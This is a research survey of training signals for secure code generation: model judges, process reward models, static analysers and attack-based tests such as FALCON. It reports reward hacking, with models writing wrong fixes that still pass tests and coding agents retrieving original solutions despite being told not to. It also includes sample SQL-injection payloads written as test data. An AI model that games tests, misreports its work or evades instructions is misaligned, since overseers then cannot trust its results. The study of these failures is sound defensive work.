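*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI built from a model in its GPT-4 family by applying preference training to written critiques of code. OpenAI paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained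 CriticGPT on these rankings.

The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could recognise when a critique sounded convincing but missed the serious problem. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

The contractors who reviewed code for comparison had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. It also reported more problems that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

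CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Most of these answers were not code.

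McAleese and colleagues did not measure security separately, but their main example is a security flaw. The task, from the Stanford experiment by Perry and colleagues, is to open a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path started with the folder's name. CriticGPT wrote that an attacker could get around this check with a symbolic link or a similarly named folder, such as `/safedir2`, and suggested the Python function `os.path.commonpath`. That function blocks the similarly named folder, but it compares paths as text, so it does not block the link unless the program first resolves the link to its real location. A rater who trusted the suggestion could approve code that is still vulnerable.

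The researchers did not train a coding assistant on ratings from people who had a critic's help, because this would have cost too much. They assumed that better ratings would produce a better assistant, but warned that a critic could add its own consistent mistakes to the ratings, which might make training worse.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its reviewers

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a later reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. CriticGPT was given only a short piece of code, whereas the Codex reviewer can search the whole project and run programs. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI gave it these abilities, and training it specifically for code review helped further.

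Programmers tend to ignore a reviewer that is often wrong, so OpenAI tuned the product not to report doubtful problems. When it trains models to write code, it instead uses automated checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. These checks can also use information about the task that a reviewer of ordinary code would not have.

The post does not say whether any of these checks look for vulnerabilities or whether secure code earns a higher reward. It gives vulnerabilities as one reason to review AI-written code, but we can't infer anything about training from that. Qwen disclosed more about Qwen3-Coder-Next, whose training included tasks that asked for secure code.

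OpenAI also has an agent that searches for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presents it under its original name, and the company renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. The agent tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and writes attacks to confirm them, according to Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false alarms fell by more than half across all the projects the agent examined. An agent that can attack a running program has much more evidence than a judge that only reads code, so we can learn little about such judges from its results.

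### SecCoderX: a judge trained on known vulnerabilities

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* introduces SecCoderX, which trains a judge model to recognise vulnerabilities and then uses its verdicts as a reward.

The researchers started with public datasets of vulnerable functions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what kinds of project might contain each function, then had a model write programming tasks likely to produce the same flaw in those projects. A function that builds an SQL command from text, for example, could lead to a task about a login service or an administrator's page. They ended up with about 24,000 tasks in five programming languages, covering 24 types of weakness.

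The team built the judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for about 37,000 labelled functions. Each explanation covered what the code does, which weaknesses might apply and whether they are present. The team then used reinforcement learning on a separate dataset to reward the model for correct verdicts.

During the assistant's training, the judge also receives the type of weakness that each task targets, so it can check for that one type instead of hundreds.

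The team measured the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged programs that are vulnerable, and its recall, which is the share of vulnerable programs that it flags. Averaged over four datasets, precision was 59% and recall was 81%. A version that was not given the type of weakness had 54% precision and 79% recall. GPT-4.1, which was given the type, matched the trained judge's precision but had 76% recall.

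Given 100 vulnerable and 100 secure programs, a judge with 59% precision and 81% recall would flag about 81 of the vulnerable ones and 56 of the secure ones. Such a judge can still be useful in training, because a secure program would earn the security reward about 44% of the time, compared with 19% for a vulnerable one, and random mistakes tend to average out over thousands of answers. But consistent mistakes don't average out, so if the judge always flags a particular safe construction, the assistant will learn to avoid it.

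### A reward that discourages deleting code

The team had no functional tests for its 24,000 tasks. Instead, it saved the original model's answer to each task as a reference and penalised new answers that strayed too far from it. The reward has four components:

- **Format** is 1 if the code is in a properly marked code block, and 0 otherwise.
- **Security** is 2 if the judge finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise.
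- **Length** is 1 if the answer is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the reference. It is -0.5 if the answer is between 30% and 50% shorter, and -2 beyond these limits.
- **Structure** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answer's syntax tree matches the reference's. A syntax tree records a program's statements and how they nest, and the comparison ignores variable names.

The components combine as follows:

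```
reward = format + security + length
         + security × length × (1 + structure)
```

Suppose the reference has 20 lines and a vulnerability. The table shows the reward for four new answers, with invented structure scores and a format score of 1:

| New answer | Security | Length | Structure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the flaw in 22 lines | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| Keeps the flaw in 20 lines | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
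| Deletes nearly everything, leaving 2 lines | 2 | -2 | 0.1 | -3.4 |
| Repairs the flaw with many new checks, in 35 lines | 2 | -2 | 0.7 | -5.8 |

Deleting the code earns less than leaving the vulnerability in place, as the team intended. But a thorough repair that makes the program much longer earns even less. When the length score is negative, multiplying it by the structure term increases the penalty for a program that resembles the reference. The team kept references as short as five lines, and with a five-line reference, adding three lines to check permissions would trigger the penalty.

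The reward also does not measure whether the code works. A missing comma, like the one that breaks answer B, would hardly change the code's length or structure.

### Does more secure code have to work less well?

The researchers tested SecCoderX on CyberSecEval and CWEval, using a measure called the Effective Safety Rate. An insecure answer scores 0, and a secure answer scores the fraction of functional tests it passes. A secure answer that passes half of its tests scores 0.5, although it would count as a failure in the secure-and-working rate.

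They compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder, which fine-tunes a model on code from before and after security fixes, and ProSec, which uses preference pairs chosen by an analyser. These are the average results on the two benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| | Secure answers | Function score | Effective Safety Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.57% | 57.25% | 32.45% |
| SecCoderX | 54.03% | 56.31% | 35.82% |
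| SafeCoder | 43.71% | 40.35% | 20.15% |
| ProSec | 48.30% | 37.15% | 20.53% |

The comparison may be unfair to ProSec, because this model was trained on ProSec data made for CodeLlama. But ProSec also cut the Effective Safety Rate of a smaller Qwen model from 28.44% to 13.08%.

Most of SecCoderX's gain came from CyberSecEval, where the rate rose from 31.98% to 37.32%. CyberSecEval has no functional tests, so Gemini 2.5 Flash read each answer and gave it a function score from 0 to 5. On CWEval, which does run tests, the rate rose only from 32.91% to 34.31%, a difference of fewer than two tasks out of 119. The function score there fell from 60.17% to 56.09%. SecCoderX clearly avoided the heavy losses of the other two methods, but there is little evidence that it produced more code that is both secure and working.

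The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. Without the judge's verdict, the share of secure answers was 5.95 points lower than with the full reward, but the function score was 3.38 points higher. Without the structure term, the share of secure answers was 1.97 points higher, but the function score was 5.55 points lower. A developer using this method can therefore choose how much functionality to risk for security by changing how closely the model must follow its old answers.

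Improving security doesn't always reduce function, since REAL improved both on database tasks. The largest losses of function probably come from training signals that don't check whether the code works, although some security measures, such as limits on file types, do restrict what the code can do.

### SecCodePRM: scoring code block by block

SecCoderX's judge gives one verdict on a whole answer. *SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a process reward model, which scores an answer step by step. Each step is a block of code that usually ends at a blank line. A step's score is the estimated probability that the block is safe minus the estimated probability that it is vulnerable, given the code before it, so scores range from -1 to 1.

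To score a whole program, the method gives more weight to blocks with low scores. For example, block scores of 0.8, -0.6 and 0.7 average 0.3, but with a typical weighting the program scores about -0.14, because the one dangerous block outweighs the two good ones.

The scores can guide a model while it writes code. The model generates several versions of the next block, and the software favours those with better security scores. Yu and colleagues report that this made code more secure without making it work any worse.

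Most of the training labels come from comparing code before and after a fix. A block in the old version is labeled vulnerable if it overlaps with a change, and every block in the repaired version is labeled secure. Some blocks will be wrongly labeled vulnerable, because not every change in a fix matters for security. If the flaw is a missing permission check, the fix may only add lines. No text in the old version would then have changed, so the rule could label all of its blocks secure.

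*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* used SecCodePRM as a training reward, weighted equally with functional tests. On held-out tests, the resulting 7B model wrote code that was both secure and working 54.5% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a model trained with REAL's static analyser instead. For 3B models, the rates were 29.5% and 38.8%. Averaging the two security rewards gave 56.9% for the 7B model and 38.0% for the 3B model, so adding SecCodePRM did not improve on the static analyser alone.

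### Why judges score 99% on one test and 60% on another

Language models chose the secure program in up to 99.5% of the pairs in CodePrefBench. But when three newer models judged single programs in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, their verdicts matched CWEval's tests only 60% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 recognised 72% of the vulnerable cases but also flagged 50% of the secure ones. The 60% to 67% range may slightly understate the models' accuracy, since a judge that noticed a real flaw outside CWEval's tests would be marked wrong. Still, it is close to the accuracy of about 63% that SecCoderX's precision and recall imply for equal numbers of secure and vulnerable programs.

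The difference is partly because the flaws in CodePrefBench were easier, as many were standard examples. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) built a harder set of 991 security pairs, mostly from programmers' changes to real projects. Athene-RM-70B, a general reward model, scored the secure version higher in 78.3% of these pairs. AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model for code, did so in 49.6%, which is no better than guessing.

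The best reward model that Paul and colleagues trained themselves scored 95.4%. They collected much of its training data in the same way as most of the test pairs, although from different projects and an earlier period, so it might do worse on other kinds of flaw.

A high score can also mean that a dataset is easy. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), a fine-tuned judge with only 0.6 billion parameters classified 95.5% of a labelled dataset correctly, compared with 50.2% for CodeQL. A model that small probably relied on patterns typical of the dataset and would have trouble analysing an unfamiliar attack.

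Judging programs in pairs also helps, because anything that makes both versions look equally risky doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose answer A is vulnerable and answer B is secure, and the judge estimates a 90% chance that A is vulnerable and a 60% chance that B is. Comparing the two, it correctly picks B as the safer one. If it judges each answer separately and flags anything above 50%, it wrongly flags B as well as correctly flagging A. A judge like this can rank programs well and still wrongly flag many secure ones. The low scores on some of the Themis pairs show that having a second version to compare is not enough when the judge cannot recognize the flaw.

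What the model is asked also matters. CodeFavor's models made far more security mistakes without a stated criterion. Telling SecCoderX's judge which weakness to look for helped less, raising its precision by five points.

Model judges do best when they already have the answer, because recognising a described flaw is much easier than finding one. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge received evidence about a known vulnerability and had to decide whether an auditing tool's finding matched it. It agreed with two doctoral students in security on 48 of 50 findings.

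Training usually resembles the harder test, because the assistant writes new programs, several answers may share the same flaw, and nobody has prepared a secure version for comparison. A judge used to provide the reward would therefore probably have an accuracy closer to 60% to 67% than to 99%, at least for models like those tested.

### What a judge that reads code can miss

A model that judges code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that evaluation can become circular when both models come from the same family. Liu and colleagues found signs of this while making training data for CodeFavor. When Llama 3 8B reviewed its own programs, it accepted 27.2% without changes, whereas the larger Llama 3 70B accepted only 17.9% of the smaller model's programs. A preference model trained on the self-reviewed data scored 87.0% on security,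 compared with 95.7% for one trained on the larger model's reviews.

The 8B model is also a weaker reviewer. But when Llama 3 70B both wrote and reviewed the programs, the security score was still only 89.4%. Part of that drop could be because a stronger writer leaves fewer mistakes to learn from.

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by Codex led to a revision, compared with 53% for changes written by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in people's code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, and the two groups of changes may differ in other ways. However, blind spots shared by the writer and the reviewer would also lower both rates for Codex's code.

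Comments in the code can also influence a judge. Liu and colleagues normally removed them because a comment can make faulty code seem correct. When they put the comments back, two of their models' accuracy at judging correctness fell, from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. Their security scores barely changed. However, the writer of those comments had not been trained to impress a judge. If a comment such as "input has been validated" raises the reward, an assistant in training will learn to write it more often. Removing comments before judging is an easy precaution, but it would leave misleading function names in place.

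A judge's false alarms, like an analyser's, can lead the assistant to change code that was already secure. In a repair experiment from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds of feedback from a judge. The share of programs the judge rated secure rose by 16 percentage points, but the secure-and-working rate on held-out tests did not improve. OpenAI's preference for over-sensitive checks in training is reasonable if the false alarms fall evenly on all kinds of code. If they fall mainly on programs that start other programs, the assistant will learn to avoid writing such programs even when the user needs one.

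A judge's accuracy can also change with its instructions. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes judges of code as sensitive to the choice of model, task format and prompt design. Developers therefore need to measure a judge's accuracy with the same prompt and kind of code they will use in training.

The code shown to a judge may not contain the evidence of a vulnerability. A judge that sees only the PJSIP function cannot detect that its caller moves past the end of the buffer. SecCoderX's judge also checks only for the weakness that the task targets, so if that weakness is SQL injection, a program with parameterized queries but no permission check can receive the full security reward. Access to the whole project would help with both problems, as it helped OpenAI's reviewer find more serious bugs. But a judge that only reads code must still predict how the program will behave, and a flaw like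 the Django timing leak is easier to find by measuring the program as it runs.

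## What do tests that attack the running program add?

Testers who attack a running program can observe its behaviour instead of predicting it from the code. But someone still has to think of the attack, build an environment to run the program in, and decide what counts as success.

### Attacking answers A and B

Here is a security test for `find_user`:

```python
def test_sql_injection():
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
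    db.execute("CREATE TABLE users (name TEXT, email TEXT)")
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES ('alice', 'a@example.com')")
    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES ('bob', 'b@example.com')")
    try:
        rows = find_user(db, "alice' OR 'a'='a")
    except ValueError:
        rows = []
    assert rows == []
```

As before, A fails and B passes. The result doesn't depend on how the function builds its command, so A would still fail if it did the pasting in a helper function, where an analyser might miss it. The `except` line lets a function pass if it refuses the crafted name, because refusing is also safe. A separate functional test that looks up O'Reilly would catch a function that refuses every name with an apostrophe.

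Suppose answer C pastes the name into the command as A does, but first rejects any name containing the word OR. It passes this test, which shows only that one attack failed. A visitor can still get the whole table by typing `x' UNION SELECT * FROM users --`, which adds a second query that returns every row and turns the leftover apostrophe into a comment.

### How researchers build security tests

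The benchmark in *CWEval* has 119 tasks covering 31 types of weakness in five programming languages. Each task asks for a single function, describes what the function should do without mentioning security, and comes with both functional and security tests. The security tests vary with the flaw. For SQL injection, they can check whether the attack changed any data. For input that could make a program hang, they set a time limit. For memory errors in C, they use a tool that reports any access to memory the program should not touch.

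Each task also has a secure reference solution that passes every test and an insecure one that works but fails a security test. Together they show that the flaw is real and that a programmer can avoid it without breaking the function.

*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 98 vulnerabilities in Alibaba's internal code, covering 22 types of weakness. A model has to write or repair one function inside a complete project. If the function fails its functional tests, the model sees the error messages and can try again, up to three times. Only code that passes the functional tests goes on to the security tests.

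In one task, a Go program measures a server's response time by running a shell command that includes the server's address. The security tests try eight addresses, each with an extra command that creates a file with a random name, and then check whether the file exists. The flawed program wraps the address in single quotes, so the shell treats seven of the eight attacks as text. Only the eighth exposes the flaw, because it contains a single quote that ends the quoted text early and lets the extra command run.

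Tests need testing too. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, built 145 tasks from known vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects, and ran each task's tests on four versions of the code:

- The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fall to the attack.
- The officially repaired version had to pass the functional tests and resist the attack.
- A reviewer who had not seen the official repair wrote another secure version, to check that the tests didn't demand one particular fix. This version passed in 143 tasks.
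- A version that refuses every request had to fail the functional tests. The researchers had to strengthen the tests for six tasks before it did.

Tests built this way can detect a missing permission check, which analysers have trouble with. One task comes from OpenEMR, a medical records program in which any logged-in user could once change a patient's record. The attack logs in as a user without the required permission and tries to make a change, while a functional test does the same as a clinician who has permission. Some models wrote code that checked only whether the user was logged in, so the attack succeeded. Others wrote code that required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician. A model had to find the project's actual permission rule to pass both tests.

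### What the tests find in current models

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* ran CWEval's tests on code from 32 models. Among the newest models, the share of answers that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every model family, nearly all working answers to the log injection tasks were insecure. Veracode's analyser had found much the same. False alarms are unlikely to explain the agreement, because CWEval's tests run the code with a forged log entry.

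The tests also found a flaw that had become more common. In one task, the program searches a text for whatever the caller supplies. Earlier models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek often write code that treats the caller's input as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. An attacker can supply a pattern that takes the program a very long time to process. A rater might prefer the newer version because it can do more.

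### FALCON: attacks without expected results

Benchmark tests exist only for tasks that someone has prepared. To get feedback on new code, developers need to generate attacks automatically. A language model can write security tests, but it has to both invent the attack and state the correct result. If it gets the result wrong, the test fails secure code or passes vulnerable code.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes a system called FALCON, in which an attacker model writes short scripts, called probes, that call the new code with hostile input. The probes do not specify the expected behavior. FALCON runs each one in an isolated environment and keeps a record, called a trace, of the input, the returned value, any errors, the commands and network connections the program attempted, and which function caused each event.

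For `find_user`, a probe might look up the crafted name. With answer A, the trace would show the name inside the SQL command that reached the database, while with answer B it would show a fixed command and the name as a separate parameter. For a function that should open files only inside one folder, a probe might put a file containing a distinctive marker outside that folder and check whether the function returns the marker.

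A probe can also produce misleading evidence. It might define its own function called `find_user` and attack that, or open the secret file itself and report a leak. FALCON rejects probes that replace the code they are supposed to attack or perform the dangerous operation themselves. After running the rest, it checks that the code under attack ran and caused the events in the trace. These checks rejected 11% of about 24,500 probes in one set of experiments, mostly after the probes had run.

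A verifier then judges the traces that remain, in three stages:

1. It reports a vulnerability if the program crashed with a memory error.
2. It applies 21 fixed detectors, each of which looks for visible signs of a particular kind of attack, such as a forged line in a log. It also clears traces with no sign of trouble.
3. If a trace is still undecided, a language model reads it and decides. This model sees the task description and the trace, but not the code.

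FALCON classifies code as insecure after one confirmed violation. If every probe is invalid, the result is "no evidence" rather than "secure".

### Five rounds of repair

The repair experiment mentioned earlier, in which a model judge reported progress that held-out tests did not confirm, also included FALCON and two other kinds of feedback. Its tasks came from CWEval, whose own tests measured the result.

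| Source of feedback | Progress it reported | Change in secure-and-working rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| A model judging the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
| A model writing tests with expected results | +11.8 points | -1.7 points |

With FALCON, the secure-and-working rate rose from 61.34% to 86.55%, a gain of 30 of the 119 tasks. In the last row, the attacker model was the same but had to state the correct result for each attack, so attacking the code is not enough if the result the model states is wrong.

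The model judge's net change was zero because its feedback gained six tasks in Python but lost four in C++ and two in Go. A developer who tested only Python would have seen the rate rise from 64% to 88% and concluded that the judge worked well.

FALCON has an advantage in this comparison because CWEval also measures security by running attacks. This bias is reasonable because running attacks is closer to what a real attacker does than reading the code is. FALCON also gives the model the attack and the trace, which may be easier to act on than a warning. Its gains were almost as large on SecCodeBench-V2, where three sizes of GPT-5.4 improved by 22.5 to 24 points.

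### Attacks as a training reward

The researchers also included FALCON in the training experiment that compared SecCodePRM with REAL's static analyser. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B on tasks from REAL's dataset, SecCodePLT+, then tested the models on 164 other tasks from the dataset with its own functional and security tests. They repeated each training run three times.

| Security reward | 3B: secure and working | 7B: secure and working |
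|---|---|---|
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

All six rewards rose during training, but with REAL and SecCodePRM, the 3B model's held-out score fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging either of these two with FALCON gave better results than using FALCON or the other reward alone. This may be because FALCON corrects the other reward's largest mistakes, while the other reward provides some information about code that the probes never tested. FALCON worked best with REAL for the smaller model and with SecCodePRM for the larger one, so the experiment doesn't show which combination developers should choose.

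The advantage over REAL is large, at 17 to 19 tasks, but another team would need to reproduce it with other models and data before developers could rely on it. The researchers tested their own method, on models far smaller than the ones people use for serious programming. The training and test tasks also came from one dataset, while most of the other comparisons used CWEval.

The training version of FALCON was also weaker than the repair version. Writing new probes at every step would have cost too much, so before training began, an 8-billion-parameter model read the untrained model's answers and wrote one set of probes per task. The researchers reused these probes for all 50 passes through the data. Because the probes were tailored to the untrained model's answers, the model could learn to earn the reward by writing different code with flaws the probes didn't catch. The held-out gains suggest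 that the models did not mainly learn to do this, but the researchers acknowledge the risk.

During training, they also left out the third stage and penalised only violations that the fixed rules confirmed. Undecided cases and "no evidence" earned the same security reward as secure code. Half of the total reward came from security and half from the share of functional tests passed:

| Answer | Functional part | Security part | Reward |
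|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, if a probe exposes the flaw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, if no probe exposes it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| An empty program | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A program that passes half of its functional tests and shows no violation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The researchers chose this rule because repeated false alarms would teach the model to write needlessly defensive code. However, the model loses no marks for any flaw the probes don't reach, and an empty program gets the same score as a working but vulnerable one. SecureVibe's reward avoids this second problem by giving no credit for security until the code works.

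### Is judging a trace easier than judging code?

To measure the verifier by itself, the researchers gave it traces from CWEval's own attacks, for which they knew the right verdicts:

| Method | Insecure cases caught | Secure cases wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, reading code | 33.58% | 17.95% | 56.68% |
| GPT-5.2, reading code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 61.16% |
| GPT-5.2, reading traces | 99.82% | 23.92% | 87.99% |
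| FALCON, crash check only | 68.34% | 2.16% | 83.05% |
| FALCON, first two stages | 97.38% | 2.33% | 97.54% |
| FALCON, all stages with GPT-5-mini | 99.83% | 2.73% | 98.68% |

In the two GPT-5.2 rows, the model made far fewer mistakes when it could see what the program had done, which supports the main idea behind FALCON. The fixed rules, which use no model, did better still. Their accuracy helps explain why FALCON, which rarely penalises secure code, was a better reward.

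The researchers wrote the detectors from MITRE's descriptions of weaknesses and did not tune them on benchmark results. But some of the rules for clearing code are very specific. One checks whether the modern AES cipher works where the outdated DES fails. The verifier may therefore be less accurate on kinds of flaws these rules don't cover.

The table also doesn't show how well a model can find attacks, because CWEval supplied them. When GPT-5.4 wrote its own probes against code it had written, it exposed a flaw in 20% of tasks with one probe per task, 36% with five to ten, and 40% with ten to twenty. A smaller attacker, GPT-OSS-20B, never exceeded 17%. Some of the code had no flaw, so 100% was impossible. Still, the results suggest that finding the right attack limits FALCON more than judging the result does.

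### Smaller gains in real projects

The researchers also added FALCON to three coding agents working on SusVibes tasks. Averaged over the agents, the share of answers that were both working and secure rose from 20.3% to 25.3% with GPT-5.4 and from 19.0% to 22.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna. All four models tested gained between 3 and 5 percentage points, or about six to nine of the 186 tasks. After repair, the best combination, GPT-5.4 in an agent called OpenCode, wrote working code for 94% of tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 33%.

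The types of flaw probably explain part of the difference from CWEval. FALCON's detectors cover 33 entries in MITRE's catalogue, while SusVibes has more than twice as many types of weakness, so a model has to judge those the detectors don't cover. Real projects also have their own security rules, and agents often don't look for them. Yu and colleagues found that coding agents came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their attempts. An attack could reveal that a permission check was missing, but the agent would still have to find out which permission the project requires.

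Training with tests that attack the program has produced similarly small gains in real projects. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built 679 training tasks from 344 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. An AI agent wrote the security tests, starting from an effect that an attacker must never achieve and then trying different ways to achieve it. The researchers accepted a set of tests only if at least one test failed on the vulnerable version of the project and passed on the repaired one.

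Training Qwen3.5-4B with these machine-written tests raised its security score by 6.2 points and its functional score by 19.7. Training it with tests written by the projects' own programmers raised the scores by 4.4 and 14.9 points. Most of the improvement was therefore in writing working code, and the 1.8-point difference in security is too small to show that the machine-written tests are better for training. But the results suggest that developers can do without human-written tests, which many projects lack.

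### Attacks nobody tried

Yu and colleagues measured how much testing with a single attack can miss. For 40 of their tasks, they wrote three variations of the original attack, for example by encoding the hostile input differently. The variations broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. These were small changes to a known attack, so the figure is weak evidence of how often such testing misses completely different kinds of flaws.

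A model that repairs its code using test results can improve only where the tests find a problem. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models some of the tests for each task and withheld others that used different kinds of attack. Under every common form of feedback, some programs passed all the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. In one group of 11 tasks, the visible tests found a fault in only 21 of 110 first attempts, and feedback led to four successful repairs.

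Showing models the visible tests before they wrote code raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points. But it lowered that share in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

Static analysers miss different flaws than attacks do, so developers can use them to look for flaws that the attacks don't find. Yu and colleagues found that analysers failed to flag 40% of the programs that the attacks broke, including some with an off-by-one limit. The analysers also flagged 27% of the programs that the attacks did not break. Some of those warnings were probably false alarms, and others may have pointed to real flaws that the attacks did not trigger.

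### Flaws that are hard to trigger

Some flaws have no obvious effect when the program runs. Code that hashes passwords with MD5 accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, just as secure code does. The flaw matters only if someone steals the hashes and works out the passwords from them. A test could check the database for MD5 hashes, but it would need a list of unacceptable methods, much like an analyser's rules. Random numbers that an attacker can predict are even harder to detect from a few runs.

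For weak cryptography, passwords in the source code and leaks of private information, Chen and colleagues found unit tests unreliable and instead have several language models vote on whether the code is secure. One task asks for improvements to a settings file that contains a database password. The program connects to the database whether or not the password is still in the file, so a judge has to check for it. For these flaws, a benchmark based on running code has the same weaknesses as a model judge.

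Even a test written to find a timing leak like the one in Django can miss it, because ordinary delays can hide small differences in response time. None of FALCON's 21 detectors tests for such leaks. One detects attacks that exhaust the computer's time or memory, but the insecure Django function responds faster than the secure one.

Design flaws, such as a password-reset link that never expires, can be easy to test for once someone has stated the rule they break. A tester can request a link, move the clock forward a week and try it. If nobody has stated the rule, a test misses the flaw, as an analyser does.

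### When the tests are wrong

A test suite can also accept programs that don't do what the user requested. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write incorrect bug fixes that would still pass the tests for public coding tasks. An older model wrote at least one such fix for 22% of the 49 tasks, and a newer model did so for an average of 58%. Rajan also checked 873 examples from a published set of training data that developers had kept because they passed the tests. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. One of the wrong fixes removed security checks from a service that issues login tokens, including the requirement to use an encrypted connection.

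These were functional tests, so the audit does not measure how often security tests accept vulnerable code. But it shows that a stronger model finds more ways to pass tests without doing the job. Adding more tests does not necessarily solve this. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the incorrect fixes, 62% of the new tests also rejected the correct fix.

Tests that reject secure code do the same harm in training as an analyser's false alarms. One functional test for the Go program in SecCodeBench-V2 measures the response time of an Alibaba server and fails the program if the response takes longer than 10 milliseconds. A correct program could fail because the test ran too far from the server.

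*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a more direct conflict, in which functional tests use values that break a security requirement, so a program that enforces the requirement fails them. The paper also points out that BaxBench runs only one to four security tests per scenario, so one mistaken test can change the result for a whole application.

Tests written for one particular fix can similarly fail code that is secure in another way. A web page can protect private data by refusing a request or by sending the visitor to a login page, but a test that expects a refusal will fail the page that redirects to a login. Wang and colleagues told their test-writing agent to check only whether the attacker gets the data. On the tasks that also had human-written tests, this made secure code fail 83% less often.

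### What the environments cost

A security test needs the whole program to run, whereas an analyser needs only the code. Yu and colleagues estimate that rebuilding an old version of a project takes a person several hours. They tried 236 recorded vulnerabilities and could use only 144. The old code would not build in 41 cases, the published attack did not work in 30, and in 21 the vulnerable code was too scattered to turn into a task.

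*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to write new BaxBench tasks, along with their functional tests and attacks. Its attacks found more insecure programs than the experts' attacks on the same scenarios, and a manual check of 71 security tests found only one that was unsound. Attacks that try to overload a program were less reliable, both in the new tests and in the original BaxBench, because the tasks often don't specify how much data the program should handle.

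A training environment also has to hide the original solution from the agent. Wang and colleagues ran 26 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes with the project history and internet access available, and told the agents not to look for the original solution. The agents still found and used it in 16% of about 5,200 runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs, mostly by searching the history. For their own training tasks, the researchers deleted the history, any installed copies of the project, and other leftover files, and blocked internet access. They also ran the security tests in a separate environment that the agent could not change.
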